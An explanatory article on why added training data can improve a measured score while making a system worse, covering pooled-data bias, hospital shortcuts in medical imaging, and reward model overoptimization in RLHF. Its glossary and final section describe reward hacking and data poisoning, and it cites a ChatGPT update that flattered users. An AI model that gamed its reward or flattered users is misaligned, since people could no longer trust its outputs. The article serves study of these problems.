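# When more training data makes an AI system worse by its designers' standards

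## How more data can improve the score and worsen the system

Machine learning builds computer systems that acquire their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. A learning system contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them little by little to reduce the system's mistakes on the examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, developers of leading AI systems train them on very large datasets and spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a system built from scratch. They collect so much data because a system trained on more examples usually does better on examples that were not in its training data.

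Training improves a measured objective, which is a number such as a loss (a measure of prediction error), an accuracy or a reward. That number only approximates the intended standard, which is what the designers want from the system whether or not anybody measures it. They may want a diagnosis that holds at the next hospital, or an answer that is true and not merely pleasing. Usually the two improve together, but sometimes added data improves the measured objective while making the system worse by the intended standard, as happened with the April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users.

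### Where data enters

Developers train a large language model in stages, and "data" means something different in each. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text, and developers score it by its prediction error. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes the result as knowledge without behaviour, because the model has absorbed a great deal but can hardly use any of it on request. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often demonstrations that pair an instruction with a good answer.

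In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This score is called a reward signal, and it can come from a software test or a user's thumbs-up. A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but not whether advice is kind or an essay is clear, so for such requests developers rely on human judgement. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how this works. Annotators compare answers and pick the more helpful or accurate one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these comparisons to predict what people prefer. Developers then train the language model to score well on these predictions. The score is therefore a prediction of what people prefer, which is itself only evidence of what the designers wanted.

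The effect of a batch of training data depends on what the model has already learned. In reinforcement learning, the current version of the model produces most of the examples (called on-policy data), so training can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows some of the time. *What Broke & Why* describes a model that was supposed to issue search queries. Before fine-tuning, its queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the format check and the reward stayed flat however many attempts it made. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar dependence on mid-training, a stage after pretraining in which developers train the model on 100 to 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of selected text, heavy in mathematics and code. One reinforcement learning recipe produced strong gains in reasoning on Qwen models, whose mid-training text was dense with reasoning,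 but failed entirely on Llama models, which had no such preparation.

### Four meanings of "more data"

A developer who wants more data has four different options. The simplest is to collect more examples from the same source, such as more patients from one hospital. When that source is exhausted, the developer can add a new one. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes a hospital that has used all its own intensive-care records and can add records from any of 11 other hospitals. Adding them might raise or lower accuracy on its own patients, and the number of records added does not determine which.

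Overall accuracy can also rise while accuracy for some groups falls. In another intensive-care study, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), adding other hospitals' entire datasets to one target hospital's training set improved accuracy overall and for white patients, but accuracy for Black patients and for those in the "Other" category sometimes fell significantly. The study found that the number of patients from a group at the added hospital did not predict whether accuracy for that group would improve, so choosing the hospital with the most such patients is not a reliable remedy. *When More is Less* (2023) reports comparable losses from adding a second hospital's chest X-rays.

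Another way to get more data is to collect it from the system's own conversations with users or attempts at tasks. Each update then changes the system that produces the data, so a habit the model learns in one update appears in the training data for the next.

Finally, a developer can run more updates against the same reward. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a reinforcement learning stage with roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Automatic checks score some answers and another language model judges the rest. The developer can generate and score any number of new answers to those prompts, but the extra examples add no information about the designers' wishes beyond what the fixed prompts, checks and judge already contain.

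### Why more data normally helps

The usual argument for more data is that random errors cancel out. If each example misses the truth by a random amount, and these errors are independent and average out to zero, they mostly cancel in a large collection. The expected squared error of the average of n such measurements is the variance of a single measurement divided by n, so ten times the data gives a tenth of that error. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, prove a version of this for a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown centre, where the fit improves, in expectation, with every added example.

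Shen and colleagues point out that many claims about the benefits of scale assume a single data source whose distribution stays fixed and matches that of the test cases. This assumption fails when more data makes a system worse. A larger dataset averages out random errors, but errors in the same direction do not cancel, so the bias remains.

### Twenty correct measurements and eighty shifted ones

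The arithmetic is easy to do in full. Someone wants to estimate a quantity and has 20 correct measurements, each with variance 1. Their average has an expected squared error of 1/20, or 0.05. Now 80 more measurements turn up, just as precise but all shifted by the same amount d. Averaging all 100 cuts the random part of the error to 1/100, or 0.01. But four fifths of the measurements carry the shift, so the average moves by 0.8d, and this adds 0.64d² to the squared error. The total is

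0.01 + 0.64d².

This exceeds 0.05 when d is larger than 0.25. A shift of that size is only a quarter of the typical random error in one measurement, so nobody would spot it by looking at individual readings.

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, give the general formula. With n correct measurements and m shifted ones, the squared error of the plain average is

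(m/(n+m))² d² + 1/(n+m).

The correct measurements alone have an error of 1/n, so adding the shifted ones hurts when d² is greater than 1/n + 1/m. The largest tolerable shift therefore falls as the collection grows. With 200 correct measurements and 800 shifted ones, it is about 0.08, compared with 0.25 for the small collection. At a shift of 0.25, where the small collection broke even, the large one has an error of 0.041 if the analyst uses everything and 0.005 if the analyst discards the 800 shifted measurements. Pooling more data has reduced the random error but not the bias, which now makes up nearly all of the 0.041.

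An ordinary test could miss the damage. Suppose d = 0.5 and the analyst checks the estimate against fresh measurements from the same mixture, one correct for every four shifted. Adding the 80 shifted measurements to the 20 correct ones cuts the error on this test from 0.21 to 0.01, excluding the scatter of the test measurements themselves, which no estimate can reduce. But it raises the error against the true quantity from 0.05 to 0.17.

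A large survey can be less accurate than a much smaller one. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations among American adults. The largest recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, while a panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, was off by 4.2 points. In April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people would have been. Adults without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, were underrepresented among its respondents, though Bradley and colleagues do not think this accounts for the whole error.

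They write the error of a survey average as a product,

ρ × √((N−n)/n) × σ,

where N is the size of the population, n the number of respondents, σ the spread of the answers, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and the fact that the survey recorded it. In a random sample ρ is close to zero. For 250,000 respondents out of some 255 million adults the square root is about 32, and σ is about 0.5 when half the population has had the vaccine. A correlation of only 0.01 then produces an error of 16 points. In India, as *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated uptake by 37 points on average in the summer of 2021, and one with 2,700 responses by 14.

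It does not follow that the analyst should throw the shifted measurements away. The trouble in the example comes from counting all 100 equally. Jain and colleagues show that with the best possible weight on the second source, using it always beats discarding it, however large the shift. For the 20 and the 80 their formula gives these squared errors:

| Shift d | The 20 alone | All 100, counted equally | All 100, best weights |
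|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.170 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.650 | 0.048 |

At a shift of 0.5, the best weighting gives the 80 measurements a combined weight of 16 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in a plain average. Jain and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real task, where a classifier judged whether film reviews from one website were positive with the help of reviews from another. Adding more outside reviews could make the classifier worse when all reviews were weighted equally, but its error kept falling under the best weights.

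The best weight depends on the size of the shift, which the analyst does not know. In practice, the analyst tries several weights and keeps the one that does best on examples set aside from the correct source. This works for film reviews but is much harder when the intended standard is something like honesty, for which nobody has a trustworthy set of correct examples.

### When the score itself gets worse

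More data sometimes worsens even the measured objective, a problem that anyone who looks at the score can see. Most researchers expect the learning curve, which plots performance against the number of training examples, to improve steadily. Loog, Viering and Mey proved that it need not, even when training and test use the same loss and all examples come from one source. One of their examples fits a line through the origin to data in which nearly every point is the same and one point in 100,000 lies much further out. A small training set almost never includes the rare point, but a larger one is more likely to, and a single occurrence pulls the line away from all the other points. Learning theory gives upper bounds on error that shrink with more data, but *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020) explains that a shrinking bound does not guarantee that the error falls at every step.

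A better-known case is sample-wise double descent. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, studies a model with 1,000 adjustable coefficients and slightly noisy data. By his formula, the avoidable error falls to 0.19 at 900 examples, rises to about 1.0 at 990, and falls to about 0.1 at 1,100. When the number of examples roughly equals the number of coefficients, only one setting of the coefficients fits the training data exactly, and fitting the noise distorts it. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same effect in neural networks that translate German into English. At some model sizes, training on 18,000 sentences gave a worse test loss than training on 4,000.

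*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves for two dozen standard methods on 72 tabular datasets and found that 11.1 per cent of the curves got significantly worse at some point as training data was added. A few methods produced most of these cases. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reports that careful tuning can remove the problem in certain settings. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, perhaps because standard training practice already suppresses it. Double descent is therefore a poor candidate for explaining what goes wrong in those models.

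*A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) distinguishes peaking, where performance worsens but recovers with still more data, from dipping, where it never recovers. Dipping is relevant to the gap between score and standard because it occurs only when the model cannot represent the truth and training optimises something other than the measure used to evaluate the result. The second condition is common, because error rates are hard to optimise directly and programmers substitute a smoother quantity. In one constructed problem in the survey, every linear classifier trained on a common type of substitute approaches the worst possible classifier as the data grows without limit, and is wrong almost every time.

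### Terms for the failures and for the usual remedy

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but that the designers don't want the system to use. A new data source can introduce one if it differs from the old source in an irrelevant way that correlates with the label.

In data poisoning, someone deliberately plants examples in training data to change what the system learns. They can aim the change at behaviour that ordinary tests seldom check.

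Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The designers made a mistake in the reward, and each further update gives the system another chance to learn behavior that exploits it.

Filtering removes examples, or parts of them, before the system learns from them. For web text, rules and classifiers usually discard pages by language, repetition or apparent quality, which leaves less data for training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes a heavily filtered dataset that keeps about 1 per cent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The remaining 3.8 trillion tokens are fewer than a standard rule of thumb prescribes for a model with a trillion parameters. In the example of the 100 measurements, a perfect filter gives the 80 shifted measurements zero weight. This works better than counting them equally with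 the other 20 once the shift exceeds 0.25, but always worse than giving them the best weight. A real filter also has to identify the shifted measurements, and it will discard some of the 20 by mistake.

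## Chest X-rays from a second hospital

Developers of medical software often combine records from several hospitals because one hospital rarely has enough. In *When More is Less*, Rhys Compton and three colleagues at New York University tested whether this makes a diagnostic model more reliable for patients at both hospitals. They used four public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC, from a hospital in Boston; CheXpert, from Stanford; one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH); and PadChest, from Spain. They compared models trained on one collection with models trained on that collection plus a second. The extra data made the model worse in 47 of 108 settings.

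Each model answered one of nine yes-or-no questions about an image. Seven questions each concerned a single disease, such as pneumonia. The eighth asked whether any of the seven diseases was present, and the ninth asked whether the image showed nothing abnormal. Four starting collections, three possible additions and nine questions give the 108 settings. The network was DenseNet-121, a standard image recogniser already trained on everyday photographs. The researchers trained it three times in each configuration, from different random starting points (called seeds).

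They judged the models by worst-group accuracy. Patients were divided into four groups by hospital and by whether they had pneumonia, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group the model handles worst. Overall accuracy would have been misleading because only about 5 per cent of the combined MIMIC and NIH images show pneumonia. A model that never reports pneumonia is about 95 per cent accurate overall, but it misses every patient who has the disease, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. An earlier study by Zech and colleagues (2018) found that pooling two sources of chest X-rays improved average accuracy on a test set from both, but accuracy in the worst group could still have fallen.

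The comparison gave the larger training set two advantages. It included images from the hospital that supplied half of the test groups, while the single-hospital model was trained on none from there. It also had more images, which helps in itself. When Compton and colleagues randomly cut the combined set to the size of the original, the share of settings that got worse rose from 43 to 51 per cent. These percentages measure how often accuracy fell, but not by how much.

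### How the hospital becomes a clue to the disease

Disease rates differ between hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, for example, that critically ill patients are overrepresented in MIMIC. About 16,600 of MIMIC's 243,000 images (6.82 per cent) show pneumonia, compared with about 1,500 of the 113,000 NIH images (1.31 per cent). In the combined set, MIMIC supplies 68 per cent of the images but 92 per cent of those showing pneumonia. Combining the collections therefore created a spurious correlation between hospital and disease, which neither had alone because all its images came from one source.

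A model can exploit the correlation only if it can tell the hospitals apart, which takes very little of the image. Compton and colleagues trained networks to identify the source of an image from smaller and smaller squares cut from its centre. With a square of 8 by 8 pixels, a network could still distinguish MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6 per cent accuracy. Identifying which of the four collections an image came from was harder. Accuracy was 73 per cent at that size, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, but rose to 99.4 per cent with a square of 128 by 128 pixels.

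Networks trained only to detect disease also encoded which hospital an image came from. A simple classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from a network's internal representation of the image, even for hospitals the network had never trained on. The same representations gave only 70 to 80 per cent accuracy in detecting the disease. People can see some of the clues too. Breathing tubes and chest drains appear in many intensive-care images, and in CheXpert a pacemaker can be a proxy for chronic heart disease.

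Suppose a certain shadow on the lung multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 20. A patient with the shadow then has a 59 per cent chance of pneumonia at MIMIC's base rate and a 21 per cent chance at NIH's. A model that can identify the hospital will therefore report pneumonia in the MIMIC patient but not in the NIH patient, for the same shadow. This is statistically sound for the combined data and lowers the training loss. But the designers wanted a judgement about the lungs, and the model now misses NIH patients whom a model trained on MIMIC alone might have caught.

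Compton and colleagues looked for signs of this behaviour by dividing patients into two groups. They called one the shortcut group, which contains the patients a model would classify correctly from the hospital alone. In the pneumonia example, these are MIMIC patients with pneumonia and NIH patients without it. The leftover group contains everyone else. A model that reads lungs better should not lose accuracy in either group, whereas one that relies on the hospital should gain accuracy in the shortcut group and lose it in the leftover group. Accuracy rose in the shortcut group and fell in the leftover group in 37 of the 47 settings where the extra data did harm.

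This is good evidence because it also counts against a more mundane explanation, that adding images from a hospital with little disease might simply make a model less likely to report disease anywhere. Each group contains one set of patients with the disease and one without, so that effect would be roughly the same for both groups. A related finding is weaker evidence, because the worst of the four sets of patients belonged to the leftover group in 44 of the 47 settings where the extra data did harm, but also in 48 of the 61 where it helped.

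The harm depended on the disease. Extra data almost always improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but rarely did for pneumonia, though the rates of both vary widely between hospitals. Cardiomegaly is easier to see, with a median worst-group accuracy of 0.36 compared with 0.16 for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on which hospital an X-ray came from when the disease is obvious. Both medians are poor by clinical standards, so these experiments compare weak classifiers. For most diseases, the losses were also larger when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one.

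### Intensive-care records, mammograms and eye scans

Harm is less common when the measure is average performance at one hospital. Shen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 training records from each. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). They trained a simple statistical model on each hospital's records plus those of one other. Adding the second hospital's records lowered AUC in 23 of the 132 pairings, never by more than 0.023, and raised it by 0.08 in the best pairing. The extra records usually helped because each hospital had so few of its own.

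They also looked for a way to choose which hospitals' data to add. Differences between hospitals in death rates or in patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict how well a model from one would work at another. A classifier trained to tell two hospitals' records apart was a better guide. The more easily it could do so, the worse a model from one hospital tended to work at the other, though the correlation was only −0.30. At one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals by this measure raised AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

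At that hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals cut accuracy in the worst demographic group from 0.750 to 0.500, even though AUC rose. At another hospital, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833. Shen and colleagues attribute these swings to small samples, since each hospital had only 400 test patients. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* also reports that choosing the hospital with the highest proportion of patients from a given group did not reliably help that group.

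Cancers are rare in screening images, so a more extreme kind of pooling is common, in which only abnormal cases are added from other sources. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, started with about 6,000 screening exams from Newfoundland and Labrador, 149 of them suspicious. They added only abnormal cases from a Chinese collection and an older collection of scanned films. On the original screening population, AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with the Chinese cases, to 0.640 with the scanned films and to 0.620 with both. At a fixed decision threshold, the share of suspicious images the model detected fell from 66 per cent to between 53 and 55 per cent.

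Every outside image in this training set was abnormal, so recognising the source was enough to label most of the positive cases. A classifier using the same image features identified the source almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998), even though all the images had been preprocessed identically. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the added cases pushed the model towards detecting the source instead of the disease.

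One of their own results fits this explanation poorly. They also tested the models on sets that included abnormal cases from the outside collections. A model that had learned to recognise those collections should have found such cases very easy, yet its AUC was only about 0.65. The added data clearly hurt, but a simpler reason may be that obvious tumours from a diagnostic clinic teach a model little about the faint signs that matter in screening. The study also trained only a final layer on top of a fixed feature extractor, which limits how far a model could adapt to the new images.

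Sometimes a second source makes hardly any difference. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five kinds of network to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the eye. Networks trained on one collection had an average AUC of 0.913 on new images from that collection and 0.702 on images from the other two. Training on two collections and testing on the third gave 0.695. The two lower scores are for images from collections not used in training, which is a harder test than the one used for the chest X-ray models.

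Adjusting the colours of every image to match a common reference raised the cross-collection figure to 0.755 without any new data. The networks had apparently been relying on the look of each collection, and adding a second collection with its own look did not fix this. However, each collection had only 485 to 705 images, and an experiment with three seeds could miss a small effect.

### Discarding images to equalise disease rates

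If the problem comes from unequal disease rates, a developer can make them equal. Compton and colleagues kept every image from the hospital with the higher rate and, from the other hospital, discarded images without the disease until the rates matched. For pneumonia in MIMIC and NIH, this means keeping all 1,500 or so NIH images with pneumonia but only about 20,000 of the 111,500 without it. MIMIC then supplies 92 per cent of both the images and the pneumonia cases, so knowing the hospital no longer helps predict the disease.

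Of the 47 settings where adding the second hospital's data had made the model worse, this balancing improved on the unbalanced pool in 45. The balanced pool also beat the original hospital's data alone in only 33 of those 45. In the other 12, the developer would still have done better not to add the second hospital. Of the 61 settings where the extra data had helped, balancing made the model worse in 26. The table gives the results by added collection, with 27 settings for each.

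| Added collection | Images | With pneumonia | Worse than one hospital alone | Worse after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 243,000 | 6.82% | 33% | 11% |
| CheXpert | 192,000 | 2.43% | 37% | 30% |
| NIH | 113,000 | 1.31% | 59% | 22% |
| PadChest | 100,000 | 4.84% | 44% | 15% |

In 43 per cent of the 108 settings, training on data from two hospitals gave worse results than training on data from one. Balancing cut that share to about 20 per cent, a large improvement for such a crude method. It worked best where the hospitals' disease rates had been furthest apart.

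Much of the remaining harm comes from discarding images. Balancing gave lower worst-group accuracy than leaving the pool alone in 27 per cent of settings. When Compton and colleagues held the number of training images fixed, so that balancing didn't reduce it, the figure fell to 16 per cent. A developer who can still choose which images to collect should therefore aim for equal rates from the start.

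Equal disease rates don't always remove the shortcut, either. They break the link between hospital and disease across the whole pool, but a link can remain among images that look alike if the image doesn't fully reveal which hospital it came from. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The models for atelectasis also carried the least information about the hospital. A classifier could identify the hospital from their representations 93 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for other diseases.

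### Why discarding can beat reweighting

Instead of discarding images, a developer could keep them all and give the overrepresented ones less weight. In the example of the 20 and 80 measurements, the best weights always beat discarding. Compton and colleagues did not test weights on X-rays, but for large neural networks discarding can work better than weighting.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Most of the blond people in the photographs were women, so a network could use gender as a shortcut, and blond men were the group most at risk of being misclassified. The researchers weighted the examples so that each combination of gender and hair colour counted equally. The smallest network misclassified 25.6 per cent of the group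 with its highest error rate. As the network grew, its average error fell, but its error in the worst group rose to more than 60 per cent.

Their explanation is that training tends to favour the rule that leaves the fewest exceptions to memorise. A large network can fit every training example by memorising individually the ones that its general rule gets wrong. Suppose that 2,700 of 3,000 images agree with a shortcut and 300 contradict it, and that a rule based on the real signs misclassifies a fifth of all images because the signs are faint. The shortcut leaves 300 images to memorise and the real signs leave 600, so the network learns the shortcut. If the developer discards all but 300 of the agreeing images, the shortcut still leaves 300 exceptions but the real signs leave only 120, so training now favours the real signs.

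Reweighting does not change this count, because once a network fits every example, there is hardly any error left for the weights to multiply. A simple linear classifier that can separate the training data perfectly reaches the same final solution with or without weights. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that, in a version of this linear setting with a very large majority and a very reliable shortcut, a big enough model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong, while a small model with no room to memorise can get less than a quarter wrong.

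Discarding data worked much better. A large network trained on only 3.4 per cent of the celebrity photographs, with the groups equal in size, had an error of 15.1 per cent in its worst group and 11.1 per cent on average. The best small network, which used all the photographs with weights, had errors of 25.6 and 11.3 per cent. So the other 96.6 per cent of the data did the large network more harm than good, at least under ordinary training. The spurious correlation was very strong here, and in simulations with equal groups, larger models were better for the worst group as well. Stronger regularisation, which discourages memorising by penalising large weights, also lowered the worst-group error but raised the average error somewhat.

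### Choosing what to discard without group labels

To equalise groups, a developer has to know which group each example belongs to. A pooled dataset usually records the hospital, but it may not record the scanner, the ward or whether the patient had a chest drain, and a model can use any of these as a shortcut.

One alternative is to score the examples by difficulty and keep only some of them. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested five such scores on ten datasets with known shortcuts. In one dataset, Waterbirds, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear against water and 95 per cent of landbirds against land. Models trained on a random 40 per cent of it had a worst-group accuracy of 58.2 per cent. Keeping the examples that were hardest for an earlier model raised this to 74.6 per cent, because many of them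 were birds on the unexpected background. Keeping the easiest lowered it to 30.2 per cent. Using the group labels to select a balanced set raised it to 83.3 per cent.

The same rule failed on the celebrity photographs, where keeping the hardest 40 per cent by the same score gave 38.3 per cent accuracy in the worst group and keeping the easiest 40 per cent gave 79.0 per cent. The rule also failed for very small selections. The hardest examples still made the least lopsided training set, but worst-group accuracy dropped, probably because they include mislabelled and very unusual ones. Even when Dharmasiri and colleagues balanced the groups exactly, filling each group with its hardest members gave results no better than choosing members at random, and often worse. With small selections of easy examples, average accuracy could stay high even when the worst group did badly.

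Someone who does not know the groups also can't easily check whether a remedy has worked. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several remedies on image tasks with little data and very strong shortcuts. Most of the remedies needed group labels, and an automated method of finding the groups worked poorly when the minority was tiny. The validation data contained so few minority examples that it was unreliable for choosing between models and settings.

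The most consistent remedy in their tests adds data instead of removing it. It generates versions of training images altered to flip the model's decision, and uses them to break the link between the shortcut and the label. Bender helped develop this method, so a comparison by an independent group would be useful.

### When imbalance helps a model drop a shortcut

Balanced data may not always be the right target. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to say whether the sum of five whole numbers between 0 and 19 was odd or even. A model could take a shortcut by checking only whether the largest number was odd or even. Chou and Hoang varied how often this shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested the models on lists where it was always wrong. A run counted as a success if the model got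 all 2,048 of these lists right at some point during training.

| Shortcut correct in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 33% of seeds succeeded | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

As the usual advice would predict, the one-layer models relied more on the shortcut the more often it worked. The two-layer models did the opposite. Chou and Hoang call their explanation shortcut saturation. At 90 per cent, a model learns the shortcut quickly and soon makes almost no error on the lists where it works, so those lists stop driving changes to the weights. The lists where the shortcut fails continue to produce large errors. By the end of training, they influenced the two-layer model about 17 times as strongly as the other lists, on average. A second layer seems to let the model learn the correct rule while the shortcut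 is still in place. Inside the successful models, attention then moved away from the largest number. These measurements fit the explanation, but nobody has yet intervened on the process to show that it causes the change.

The result also held when the shortcut was instead the first number in the list, and for tasks with three possible answers, where even a shortcut that was right less often than chance helped. The effect of depth was less consistent, and on one of the three-answer tasks a one-layer model did better than every two-layer model. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer runs reached a perfect score at 90 per cent, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to the shortcut.

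This is not a case against balancing hospital data. In the balanced two-answer task, the shortcut is right half the time, no better than chance, so a model that fails there has failed to learn the sum rather than relied on the shortcut. The sum is a hard rule for a small network to find. When Chou and Hoang made the sums easier by using only numbers from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head models succeeded in every run on balanced data.

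## Training against a learned reward: the score rises after quality falls

The X-ray models learned from a fixed set of labelled images, but in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model being trained (the policy) keeps writing new answers, which a reward model scores. People don't check most of these scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training makes the policy produce more of it, and the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward model overoptimization.

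### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with an added output that gives a single number for a whole answer. If it gives the two answers in a human comparison scores r₁ and r₂, a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference into the probability that a person prefers the first:

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that the answers people chose have high predicted probabilities. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

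Developers can use the trained reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy's weights.

### A large model in place of people

Researchers have to measure both the score and the quality throughout training to see them diverge, and asking people to judge that many answers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies from the GPT-3 family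 against the proxies and recorded both the proxy score, which is the measured objective here, and the gold score, which stands in for the intended standard.

They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point. Each answer the changed policy writes has a ratio, which is how many times more likely the answer is under that policy than under the original. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios, and it is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence.

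For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 and a distance of 2.4. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a divergence of about 10 and a distance of 3.2, so 60 times as many candidates move the policy only a little further.

### The fitted curves

The gold score first rose and then fell. With the starting score set to zero, these formulas fitted it well:

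- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α determines the early gains, and β determines the losses that later overtake them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right at the start of training.

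With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives a gold score of d − 0.1d², which peaks at d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, but it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, so the table sets it equal to d.

| Distance d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
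| 10 | 10 | 0 |

A developer who sees only the proxy score has no reason to stop at d = 5. By d = 10, the proxy score has doubled and all of the improvement in quality is gone. The numbers are only illustrative, because reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would require generating about 200 billion answers to each prompt.

The decline is more gradual under the reinforcement learning formula. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also moves the policy much further for the same improvement. Each update starts from the result of the last one, whereas best-of-n sampling always searches near the original policy. Distance is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. Their gold scores look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though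 reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

The same shape of curve appears with direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to ones written by people. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

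### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer with a proxy score 4 points above average then has an expected gold score only 2 points above average, because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors that raise it. But answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average, so this kind of error can make the gains smaller than the proxy score suggests but can't make quality fall.

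Gao and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in all the training comparisons, the reward model could learn to favour length. The policy's answers would then grow longer, and the reward model would keep rewarding extra length after it stopped helping. The hospital shortcut was also a pattern that held in the training data and failed elsewhere. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it moves the policy towards answers for which the pattern fails.

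Correcting for length does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between distance and win rate, but did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse. A reward model can contain many such patterns, and a developer can correct only for those someone has noticed.

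### More comparisons or more training

"More data" can mean more human comparisons, which improve the reward model, or more answers for a fixed reward model to score, which eventually make the policy worse.

Gao and colleagues' proxies, whatever their size, were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Training a proxy on the same set four times did not improve the gold score, but training it once on four times as many comparisons improved the score substantially.

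They found no neat formula for how α and β change with the number of comparisons, but the example shows how much a better reward model could help. If it halves β to 0.05, the gold score peaks at d = 10 instead of 5, and the peak rises from 2.5 to 5. Under the old reward model, all the gains were gone by d = 10.

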